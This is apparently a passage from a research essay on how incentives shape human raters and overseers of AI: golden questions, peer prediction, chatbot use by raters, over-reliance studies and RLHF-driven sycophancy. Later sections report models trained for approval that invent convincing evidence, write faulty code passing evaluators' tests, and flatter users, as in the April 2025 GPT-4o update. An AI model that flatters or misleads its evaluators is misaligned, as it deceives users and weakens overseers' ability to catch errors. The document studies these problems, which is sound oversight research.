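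Knowing the purpose made people do more work. In the tumor group, 80.6% labeled at least one image, compared with 76.2% of those who didn't know the purpose and 72.3% of those who knew their labels would be thrown away. The tumor group was also about 23% more likely to label five or more images, even though pay fell from 10 cents for the first image to as little as 2 cents for later ones.

In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, telling workers that they were labeling tumor cells didn't clearly make them more accurate. Workers found 91% of the cells on average, and those told about the tumors did about as well as those told nothing. Workers who were told that their labels would be thrown away found about 7% fewer cells. Chandler and Kapelner attribute this to a lack of meaning, but these workers may also have been less careful because they could assume that nobody would check and reject their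 labels.

Volunteers offer another test, because they have no financial reason to take part. In the Planet Hunters project, members of the public look for planets around distant stars by examining graphs of each star's brightness, called light curves, for the small dip that occurs when a planet passes in front. It is easy to miss a dip or see one that isn't there. Mao and colleagues gave 356 MTurk workers light curves that volunteers had already examined, and randomly assigned each worker to one of three kinds of pay. The Planet Hunters team had added simulated dips to some of the curves, so the researchers knew where those dips were.

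| Group | Marks per light curve | Share of marks that were correct | Share of dips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| Workers earning 1.97 cents per mark | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Workers earning 3.31 cents per light curve | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Workers earning 8 cents per minute | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Volunteers found the largest share of the dips, but workers paid by time came close and made fewer false marks. The volunteers' accuracy fell less as the dips became harder to see. On the hardest light curves, their marks were more often correct than those of workers paid per mark or per curve. The reason could be interest in the project or greater skill, since some Planet Hunters volunteers are serious amateur astronomers who write their own software to analyze the data. The volunteers also used a different interface, so their results are only roughly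 comparable with the paid workers'.

The comparison among the paid workers is more reliable. None of them earned more for being right, and their average hourly earnings were similar, but those paid for each mark made about 40% more marks than those paid for their time. Mao and colleagues had suspected that workers paid per mark might come to "see" more dips without being dishonest. A company that pays raters for each error they report in an AI's answer might likewise get more false alarms.

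Volunteers who are interested in a project have a reason to want its labels to be right, as do people who will use the labels. But a volunteer who misses a planet usually never finds out and loses nothing, whereas an astronomer who books telescope time to follow up a false sighting loses a night of observations. Enthusiasm can also give volunteers a stake in a particular answer, because someone who joined the project to discover a planet may be too quick to see one.

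### Hidden questions with known answers

Ho and colleagues could pay for accuracy because they had planted the spelling mistakes. A labeling company doesn't know the right answer to most of the questions it sends out, so it has to estimate accuracy. It can have experts redo a sample of the work or check how often raters agree with each other. It can also mix in questions whose answers it already knows, called golden questions, and judge each rater by those.

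Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyze this method for raters who compare AI answers. In one version of their model, a rater reads a question carefully with probability θ and otherwise guesses at random. If careful readers choose the expected answer with probability p, the rater's chance of choosing it is

**θp + (1 − θ)/2**

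If the right answer is so clear that every careful rater chooses it, then p = 1. A rater who always reads carefully gets every golden question right, and one who reads half of them carefully gets 75% right. If careful raters are evenly split, p is 0.5 and the formula gives 50% for any θ, so the question can't be used to measure how careful a rater was. Golden questions therefore need clear answers. They also need to look like ordinary questions, because a rater who can spot them will read them carefully and rush through the rest.

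The company then has to turn the results into pay. In the scheme that Liu and colleagues study, it works like this:

1. The company announces a base payment and a bonus for passing a test.
2. The rater decides how much care to take, which the company can't observe.
3. The company estimates the rater's care from *n* golden questions.
4. The rater gets the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

This is a principal-agent model, the standard economic model of someone who hires another person but can't see how hard they work. Ideally, the company would observe the rater's care and pay for it. Inferring care from a test is worse, partly because even a careful rater can fail by bad luck. Liu and colleagues assume that raters dislike this risk, so the company has to pay them more to accept it.

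Asking more golden questions makes the test more accurate, but raters can respond by taking less care, which limits the benefit. If their care never changed, the chance of misjudging someone comfortably above the pass mark would shrink exponentially as the number of questions grew. With 10 golden questions and a pass mark of 80%, a rater who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time, while one who is right 83% of the time passes only 77% of the time, so extra care noticeably improves the chance of a bonus. With 1,000 questions, both pass more than 99% of the time, so the better rater can take less care with almost no risk of losing the bonus. If the company raises the pass mark, it faces the same problem at the higher mark, because raters have little reason to be much more accurate than the test requires, and those close to the pass mark are the hardest to judge.

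Liu and colleagues prove that, because of this, the company's loss compared with the ideal shrinks only at the rate Θ(1/√(*n* log *n*)), where *n* is the number of golden questions and Θ means the rate is exact apart from a constant factor. At that rate, going from 25 golden questions to 100 cuts the loss by a little more than half, and halving it again takes about 320.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a contract does better if pay rises steadily with the rater's score. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so four times as many questions cut it to a quarter, and no other contract shrinks it at a faster rate. Every additional correct answer earns the rater something, so there is no pass mark to hover around.

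In the golden questions paper, Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people and asked each to pick the safer of two AI answers to nine prompts. Two of the nine were golden questions, and everyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with a note that marked them as attention checks and gave the answer to choose. Since both groups could earn the bonus, the experiment tested how the type of golden question affects labeling, not whether bonuses work.

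People who passed the disguised questions were right on 92.2% of the other seven prompts, and people who failed them were right on 81.1%. For the labeled attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Disguised questions therefore seemed better at identifying careless raters, though with so few people the difference could be chance. Both groups could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

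### Paying raters to agree

Some questions have no answer key because reasonable people disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes judging raters on such questions by whether they are consistent with themselves. A person with unusual tastes can still be consistent, while someone who guesses at random will often contradict an earlier answer.

Peer prediction takes another approach and compares raters with each other. Simply paying two raters when they agree would be easy to exploit, since both could always choose the first answer. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a way around this in 2013. Their rule rewards agreement on the same question but subtracts the agreement that would be expected from the raters' general habits:

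**score = agreement on the same questions − agreement between answers to different questions**

Suppose two raters each compare pairs of AI answers, and the better answer comes first half the time. If both read carefully and each is right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of the questions they share (0.8 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 when both are wrong). One rater's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question 50% of the time. Their score is the difference between these two rates, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If both always choose the first answer, both rates are 100% and they score zero. A rater who guesses at random also scores zero on average, even if the other is careful. So each has a reason to read the answers, provided the other does too.

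Raters can still get a high score by colluding. If two raters always choose the longer answer, they agree on every shared question. As long as the longer answer comes first half the time, their answers to different questions match only 50% of the time. Their score is then 0.50, almost three times what they would get by reading carefully. They may not even need to talk to each other, because length is an obvious cue. They would also pass the self-consistency check, because raters who always choose the longer answer never contradict themselves.

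Paying raters for agreeing with a peer can make their ratings less random, but it discourages them from reporting mistakes that most raters miss. Suppose an AI-written program contains a bug that only one rater in ten would spot. A rater who spots it and marks the program down will probably disagree with their peer and earn less.

A company could mix in golden questions where the longer answer is clearly worse, or where experts have confirmed a subtle bug. This would make the simplest kinds of collusion risky, but the company can only write questions to catch shortcuts it has already thought of.

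### Raters who hand the work to AI

Raters can now avoid most of the effort by asking a chatbot. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of MTurk workers asked to summarize research abstracts had used a language model. In a follow-up study, they put the share at about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

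Those figures are now old, and they come from writing tasks. Choosing the better of two answers takes only a click, so a chatbot saves raters reading but not typing. A click also leaves no text that might reveal they used AI. AI has also become better at passing checks. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent built to fill in online surveys passed 99.8% of attention checks. That result doesn't show how many raters use AI.

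The methods above offer little protection against raters who consult a chatbot. Liu and colleagues chose golden questions for which a reward model predicted people's preference with more than 99.99% confidence. Such questions are good for catching people who guess, but a chatbot would probably get them right too. Two raters who consult the same chatbot will also tend to agree with each other, so they would earn well under peer prediction. A bonus for accuracy could even encourage raters to use a chatbot, if it is more likely than they are to pass the test.

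Labels may not be worse when raters rely on a chatbot. At Bing, GPT-4 matched searchers' own judgments more often than typical crowd workers did. But a developer who pays for human labels usually wants a judgment that doesn't come from an AI. If the chatbot and the model in training make the same mistake, a rater who relies on the chatbot will approve it.

### When nobody has the answer

An answer key can only reward raters for matching whoever wrote it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that whether this is good depends on why the developer wants the raters' judgments. If raters are there to apply the developer's standards to more cases than its staff could handle, a rater who departs from the key has made a mistake. If they are there to provide independent evidence, the rater might be right when the key is wrong. And if they represent the public on a question such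 as what a chatbot should refuse to discuss, Coyne thinks the developer has no reason to expect them to agree with the key or even with each other.

Answer keys also work best on easy questions. Golden questions have to be clear and resemble the ordinary work, but when that work is hard, clear questions stand out. An experienced programmer reviewing AI-written code would soon notice that some bugs were suspiciously obvious, and could earn the bonus by catching those and skimming everything else.

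One solution is to plant errors that are hard to find, as the Planet Hunters team did by adding faint simulated dips to real data. Because the team had created the dips, it knew the right answer even when they were difficult to see. An AI company can likewise insert subtle bugs into working programs and pay reviewers who catch them. This rewards careful work on problems that the company couldn't reliably solve itself, but only for kinds of bugs that someone already knows how to make.

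## Do stakes stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers?

Overseers of AI often start with an answer and can finish by agreeing with it, whereas people who look for spelling mistakes or faint planets have to find the answer themselves. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when the person's own judgment would have done better. Psychologists have named two tendencies that lead to it. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes.

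If people accept wrong answers mainly to save effort, paying them more for being right should make them do it less. In five experiments, researchers offered people money while they worked with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Money reduced over-reliance in one experiment, as did money combined with feedback in another. In two others, a bonus made little or no difference. In the fifth, a bonus changed which button people clicked much more than it changed their answers.

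### Mazes and puzzles

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the way out of large mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct, and a simulated AI suggested which to choose. To test the effect of money, the researchers had 114 people solve half their mazes for 1 cent per correct answer and half for 50 cents. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid 50 cents.

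Everyone worked at both rates, so differences between groups of people can't explain the result. But the design may exaggerate the effect of money, because someone who has just earned 50 cents a maze may not bother with mazes worth a cent. Each person also saw only four wrong suggestions.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles with a tempting answer that a little thought shows to be wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which sometimes gave faulty advice. In the third study, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents for each correct answer and immediately learned whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, while people with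 neither the pay nor the feedback rejected 20%.

Even with both pay and feedback, people followed faulty advice more often than not. Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so the result doesn't show how much either contributed. Feedback could have worked without pay, since someone who has just seen the chatbot get a puzzle wrong has a reason to check its next answer.

### Fact-checkers and cross-examiners

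Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used a task closer to real oversight. People recruited online judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already labeled the sentences, and their labels served as the answer key. An AI fact-checker also judged each sentence by splitting it into claims, searching the web, selecting quotes, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed.

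The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while individual raters averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The bonus experiment's results come from those 280 sentences. Raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

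Raters working without AI help were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. On sentences the AI had got wrong, their accuracy was 61.4% without the bonus and 67.1% with it. These raters never saw the AI's verdicts, so they can't have improved by relying on it less. Jain and colleagues think the bonus may have helped on harder sentences. That is possible, but the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the overall figures imply that accuracy on the other sentences fell by about a point.

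Other raters saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, and the bonus didn't stop them from over-relying on the AI. On sentences the AI had got wrong, they still did much worse than raters who could earn the bonus but had no AI help. The gap was, if anything, wider than it had been without the bonus.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also found no significant effect of a bonus, but its test of the bonus was weak. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a chatbot for as long as they liked but couldn't look anything up. The researchers told half of them about a possible £6 bonus, on top of about £18 in pay.

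People earned the bonus if another copy of the model became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on 72 similar questions after reading one of their conversations and imitating how they had questioned the chatbot. Nobody earned it. Someone could get all four questions right and still miss the bonus, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of paying for accuracy.

The study is more informative about what people can achieve by questioning an AI. Participants were right 55% of the time before consulting the chatbot and 71% afterwards. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting its first answer.

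### A bonus for working alone

In the remaining experiment, Holstein and colleagues paid people extra for not accepting the AI's answer. They showed 180 people up to 30 distorted photographs, each with an AI's guess at what it showed and an indication of how confident the AI was. People could accept the guess, or go to another screen and choose one of 16 categories themselves. They had five minutes for the whole task. The researchers chose photographs on which the AI was right about half the time, and randomly assigned people to three ways of being paid:

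- A comparison group earned 6 pence for every correct answer, however they reached it.
- A second group earned 3 pence for a correct answer, plus a uniform bonus of 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the photograph themselves.
- A third group earned 3 pence for a correct answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence for solving it themselves, but only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

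Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's guess. The comparison group accepted 50.5% of guesses, people with the uniform bonus 13.0%, and people with the targeted bonus 19.9%. But accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% in the comparison group, 63.2% with the uniform bonus and 65.3% with the targeted bonus.

Holstein and colleagues report these differences in accuracy as highly significant, but the differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, a difference that small would normally be well within the range of chance, and the researchers' weighting of participants seems to overstate how certain the results are. The targeted bonus had a larger effect on the ten photographs where people tended to do better than the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%.

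Many people with the uniform bonus appear to have copied the AI. Accepting a correct guess earned them 3 pence, while choosing to solve the photograph and then entering the same guess earned 6. They entered the AI's guess as their own answer 45.4% of the time, versus 17.3% in the comparison group. Some of these matches were honest, because people who solve a photograph themselves will often agree with the AI. But one participant told Holstein and colleagues that they usually chose to solve a photograph for the extra money, even if the AI had it right.

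The speed of people with the uniform bonus also suggests that they were copying the AI's guesses. The researchers had expected each photograph to take about 20 seconds to solve, which would allow 15 in five minutes. This group chose to solve nearly all of their photographs, yet got through 26.9 on average, slightly more than the comparison group. Copying was less tempting with the targeted bonus, which applied only where the AI's guess was likely to be wrong.

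| Experiment | Task | People | What they stood to gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Large mazes | 114 | 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct answer | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted |
| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning puzzles | 450 | 20 cents per correct answer, with instant feedback | Rejection of faulty advice rose from 20% to 42% |
| Jain and colleagues | Fact-checking | About 70 per group in the main experiments | Double pay for 80% accuracy | No significant change in overall accuracy, and no drop in over-reliance |
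| Recchia and colleagues | Law, medicine and Lojban | 192 | £6 if their questioning strategy helped another model | No significant effect |
| Holstein and colleagues | Distorted photographs | 180 | 3 or 6 pence extra for solving alone | Far fewer guesses accepted, almost no change in accuracy |

### Why the results differ

The size of the payments doesn't explain the pattern. At the maze researchers' usual rate of $4 for 20 minutes, 50 cents was two and a half minutes' pay, which is a lot for one maze. But the fact-checkers could double their pay and barely improved, while in the puzzle experiment 20 cents together with feedback doubled the rejection rate.

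A better explanation is that extra effort exposes some errors and not others. Anyone can check a suggested maze exit by tracing a path to it, and finding a path confirms the answer. A second look also helps with the puzzles. But a fact-checker may search for a long time without finding a page that shows whether a claim is true, and looking longer at a distorted photograph doesn't make it clearer. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that a bonus improved crowd workers' accuracy on tasks where spending more time was associated with better results.

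In the fact-checking experiment, the bonus seemed to slow raters down whatever kind of AI help they had, so they were probably trying harder, but they were hardly more accurate. Practice may have mattered more. In a later round with no bonus and no AI help, raters from the same pool, who by then had more fact-checking experience, were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences. That is a gain of almost seven points, compared with less than two from the bonus, although some of the larger gain may reflect which raters came back.

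Comparisons between experiments can't show whether pay has a larger effect when errors are easier to spot, because the tasks, payments and people all differed. A better test would vary both pay and the difficulty of spotting errors within one task. Vasconcelos and colleagues offered both rates of pay to people who saw only the AI's suggested exit from a maze and to people who also saw its path drawn on the maze, which made errors easier to spot. But they tested the effects of pay and of the drawn path separately, so their results don't show whether pay had a larger effect when the path was drawn.

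Feedback could also explain why some bonuses worked, since it shows people that the AI makes mistakes and that checking is worthwhile. But the people solving mazes learned whether their answers were right only during training, and money still reduced their over-reliance later. So instant feedback isn't necessary for a bonus to work, though it may help. In real oversight, a company could give instant feedback only where it already knows the answer, such as on golden questions and planted errors.

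The rules of a bonus also matter. The fact-checkers had to reach 80% accuracy to earn theirs, but the average rater managed less than 70% on the hardest sentences. Someone who is right 70% of the time has an 11% chance of reaching that target over 36 ratings, the average number in the main experiments. Some raters may have decided that they couldn't earn the bonus, as some workers probably did when Ho and colleagues asked them to find every mistake.

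Paying for accuracy can even encourage people to accept an AI's answers. If the law and medicine study had paid a bonus for each correct answer, participants would have earned the most by accepting the chatbot's first answer every time. They would have been right on three questions out of four, but would have accepted all of the chatbot's mistakes. This problem grows as AI improves, because when an AI is right 95% of the time, a rater can be 95% accurate by approving everything. A company that wants raters to catch the other 5% could pay them much more for catching an error than for approving a good answer, and penalize false alarms.

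Finally, the experiments measured reliance in different ways. Vasconcelos and colleagues counted every wrong suggestion that a person chose, but someone guessing at random among the four exits would match a quarter of the wrong suggestions without relying on the AI. Jain and colleagues compared people who had AI help with people who didn't, on the same sentences. This is closer to the strict meaning of over-reliance because it shows whether people would have done better alone.

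Holstein and colleagues measured reliance by how often people clicked to accept the AI's guess, whether it was right or wrong. They didn't count people who clicked to solve the photograph themselves and then copied the guess. The uniform bonus reduced this measure by 37.5 percentage points, but the share of answers that matched the AI's, including both accepted and copied guesses, fell by less than 10 points. On photographs where the AI did better than people, the uniform bonus reduced the share of guesses people accepted from 73.4% to 29.7%, yet their accuracy rose slightly. They were probably still using the guesses after clicking to solve the photographs themselves.

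### Research that makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Money can make people check more, but checking doesn't always reduce their trust in a wrong answer. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on subjects similar to those in the first study. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. For each question, they gave the probability that each possible answer was correct, read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave new probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave their final probabilities.

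Reading the AI's answer made people more confident in it, and their confidence rose again after the research, even on questions where the AI was wrong. The same thing happened with the last 39 participants, who could almost double their pay by earning $15 for each correct answer on top of $17.50 for completing the question. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the higher pay and had also changed the instructions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of money.

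The conference version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), includes participants' own explanations. Many had become more sure of the AI's answer because their research turned up nothing that contradicted it. One person who struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." A wrong answer can also contain many true statements. If an AI describes three legal rules correctly but misapplies one, a reader who looks up all three will find that the AI described each of them correctly.

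People can reasonably trust an answer more after looking for errors and finding none. Suppose someone starts out 75% confident in an AI's answer. If the answer is wrong, their research turns up a contradiction 40% of the time. If it is right, they still think they have found a contradiction 10% of the time, because they misread something. Their confidence should rise to 82% if they find no contradiction and fall to 43% if they find one. When the AI is wrong, they will find nothing 60% of the time and become more confident in a mistake. But their average confidence in the wrong answers they research should fall from 75% to 66%.

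The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. That suggests they gave too much weight to supporting evidence or to a failure to find problems, as confirmation bias would predict. Alternatively, some may have trusted the AI too little at first and corrected this later. In either case, their research did not make them doubt the wrong answers, as an overseer would need it to. Ten other people answered the questions using only web searches and were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who had seen the AI's answers.

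In a trial by Bowman and colleagues, people using an unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot itself. Recchia and colleagues also offer a less encouraging explanation for this result, which is that some participants may have answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and trusted the chatbot if they didn't. In the trial's transcripts, people who answered factual questions correctly had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who answered incorrectly, and people did best when they sent none.

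People using that strategy can score higher than the chatbot without noticing a flaw in anything it says. If they are certain of 20% of the answers and accept a 75% accurate chatbot's answers to the rest, they will be right 80% of the time. The advantage disappears once the chatbot knows everything they know. The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. The pattern didn't appear on the trial's other task, in which participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to finish.

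Some people can catch errors by questioning an AI, though. In the 192-person study, each participant faced one question that the chatbot initially answered wrong, and 72 participants got it right. Of those 72, 40 drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from what the chatbot told them. For another 20, the chatbot simply changed its answer to the right one. Drawing out contradictions will work less well on AIs that make consistent mistakes.

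### Changing what people see

An AI company can also try to reduce over-reliance by changing what its raters see. In the maze experiment, half the participants saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, so an error appeared as a line running through a wall. Seeing the path reduced over-reliance by an estimated 2.47 on the scale Vasconcelos and colleagues used, while raising the pay from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced it by an estimated 0.93.

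The form of the explanation mattered. In other experiments by the same team, a written list of directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because it was too much work to follow. When the drawn path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. But the researchers could mark each error because they knew where it was, and an AI that could locate its own error could usually correct it.

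Jain and colleagues tested a method that doesn't require knowing where the errors are. They showed some raters the AI fact-checker's search results and the quotes it had selected, but hid its reasoning and verdict. On the low-confidence sentences, with no bonus on offer, these raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters without help.

Showing raters only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged incorrectly, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, so there was no sign of over-reliance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were about 85% accurate when the AI was right, but much less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Hiding the verdict therefore removes good advice as well as bad.

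Selecting quotes seems to have mattered, since search results alone didn't help. Quotes can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, and raters who don't see its conclusion have to reach their own. But the evidence that hiding the conclusion helped is weaker than the evidence that the quotes did. Raters who saw everything except the AI's confidence were right 69.8% of the time, and the difference from 73.3% could be due to chance.

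Showing people arguments for both sides had mixed results. Fact-checkers who saw AI-written arguments for and against a sentence didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than fact-checkers without help. They may have ignored the arguments, which were very long. In the law and medicine study, people who read arguments for both answers did better on questions where the chatbot was wrong, but not overall.

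A company can also choose which answers people check. When Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict on sentences where it was confident, and used the majority vote of evidence-assisted raters on the other 280, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the AI's accuracy figures imply that more than half of its roughly 236 errors were on sentences where it was confident, which nobody would check under this arrangement. The targeted bonus for photographs has the same weakness, because it encourages effort only where the AI is unsure.

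The help that works best may also change as raters improve. In the later round of fact-checking, when raters had more experience, showing them only the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

### Small payments and real dependence

All five experiments tested the effect of payments, and none involved people who needed the answer. Someone who uses an AI's legal advice or puts its code into a product can lose much more than a bonus. They may also know more about the subject, and over months of use they can learn where the AI tends to fail. These differences could make them better at catching errors than people recruited for an afternoon.

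But dependence also makes an answer harder to reject. A programmer who rejects an AI's code still needs working code and may have to write it, while a rater who calls a sentence inaccurate has finished the job. People who use AI all day may also have little at stake in any one answer, especially when someone else bears most of the loss. Relative to the effort of checking, 50 cents for a maze could be a stronger incentive than many office workers have to check an AI's meeting summary.

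The failures with difficult material may be more likely to carry over to real use than the successes with mazes. A person whose lawsuit depended on a point of evidence law might search longer than the freelancers did and still end up just as confident in the wrong answer. But they would also have a good reason to pay a lawyer, which few people would do for a $15 bonus.

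## Do people who depend on an AI reward it for flattery?

Someone who asks an AI whether to sue a former employer needs accurate advice, but probably also hopes to hear that they have a strong case. If they click thumbs-up, they may be rewarding the accuracy or the good news. Companies that train on such clicks could therefore make their models sycophantic, which would harm the users who gave the feedback.

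There is good evidence that people rate agreeable answers highly, including answers about their own lives. The evidence that users do this more than hired raters is weaker, and ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy.

### From a slight preference to a habit

When raters choose agreeable answers slightly too often, the reward model gives such answers slightly higher scores, and training amplifies the difference. In the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues analyze, if raters prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, a model that flatters half the time can end up flattering 88% of the time. But the same training raises a model that starts at 1% to only about 7%. So the bias adds the most flattery on questions where the model already sometimes agreed with the user and sometimes corrected them.

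Average scores can also be misleading. Suppose corrections usually score higher than flattery, but the highest scores go to a few unusually charming answers that flatter. Gentle training would make corrections more common, but strong training could make flattery more common because it concentrates on the highest-scoring answers.

A reward model may learn that agreement is good in general even if the raters make no mistakes. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that when users are mostly right, raters who reward agreement are mostly right too. The reward model may then reward agreement when a user is wrong.

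### What hired raters rewarded

The best-known early evidence comes from hired raters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which paid workers played users and picked the more helpful of two responses. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices when the others stayed the same.

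Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response won. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Workers also favored truthful responses.

For a second test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply as persuasive as they could, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

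The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 chatbot scored a reply that agreed with a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Explained corrections usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. These workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no pride to protect, and they couldn't look anything up. Their mistakes probably reflect how hard it was to tell which reply was true.

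Training had mixed effects. Claude 2 became more likely to repeat a user's mistake as its training went on. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was also present before this stage of training.

### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They trained small models either to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice, or to write programs. They then asked people to judge output from before and after training.

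The 35 people judging story answers had three minutes per answer, and the 10 students judging programs had ten minutes per program. All of them had a financial stake. A correct judgment of a story answer earned $3 and an incorrect one earned $1.50, while a confident and correct judgment of a program earned $9.

| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
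|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | A model of how people had judged similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | A model of votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more accurate. The evaluators made an effort, using the full three minutes on the story questions and spending slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before. But the trained models were better at inventing convincing evidence, and they wrote faulty programs that passed the few tests an evaluator had time to try.

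A later post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the training examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. The model being trained couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so the training could only teach the model to sound persuasive.

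Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the version trained on Chatbot Arena votes and switched to a newer model that could process longer texts. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original version's had stayed near 50%. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, although they found that the programming setup had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

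The human study still shows that people paid for accuracy can become much worse at spotting mistakes when better arguments accompany them. But it is now weak evidence that ordinary training on hired raters' judgments produces such arguments. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval can create an incentive to mislead people, and say that user feedback has already done this in a real product.

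### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

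OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before the launch. Its automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions.

The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

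In this case, people who used the model for their own purposes approved of it, while some people whose job was to test it had doubts. The testers didn't need the model's answers, but that may not be why their judgment was better. They were also experienced, knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, and could compare many conversations. A user who gets one warm reply about their business plan can't easily find out that the model praises everyone else's plan too.

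User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching the weekend it realized its mistake, so users' reactions may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it. The company also changed several things at once. It says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift but doesn't estimate by how much.

### Do users reward flattery more than hired raters do?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta come closest to a direct comparison. They took three sets of human ratings and used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim in each example was valid and how far each response agreed with it. This let them distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement.

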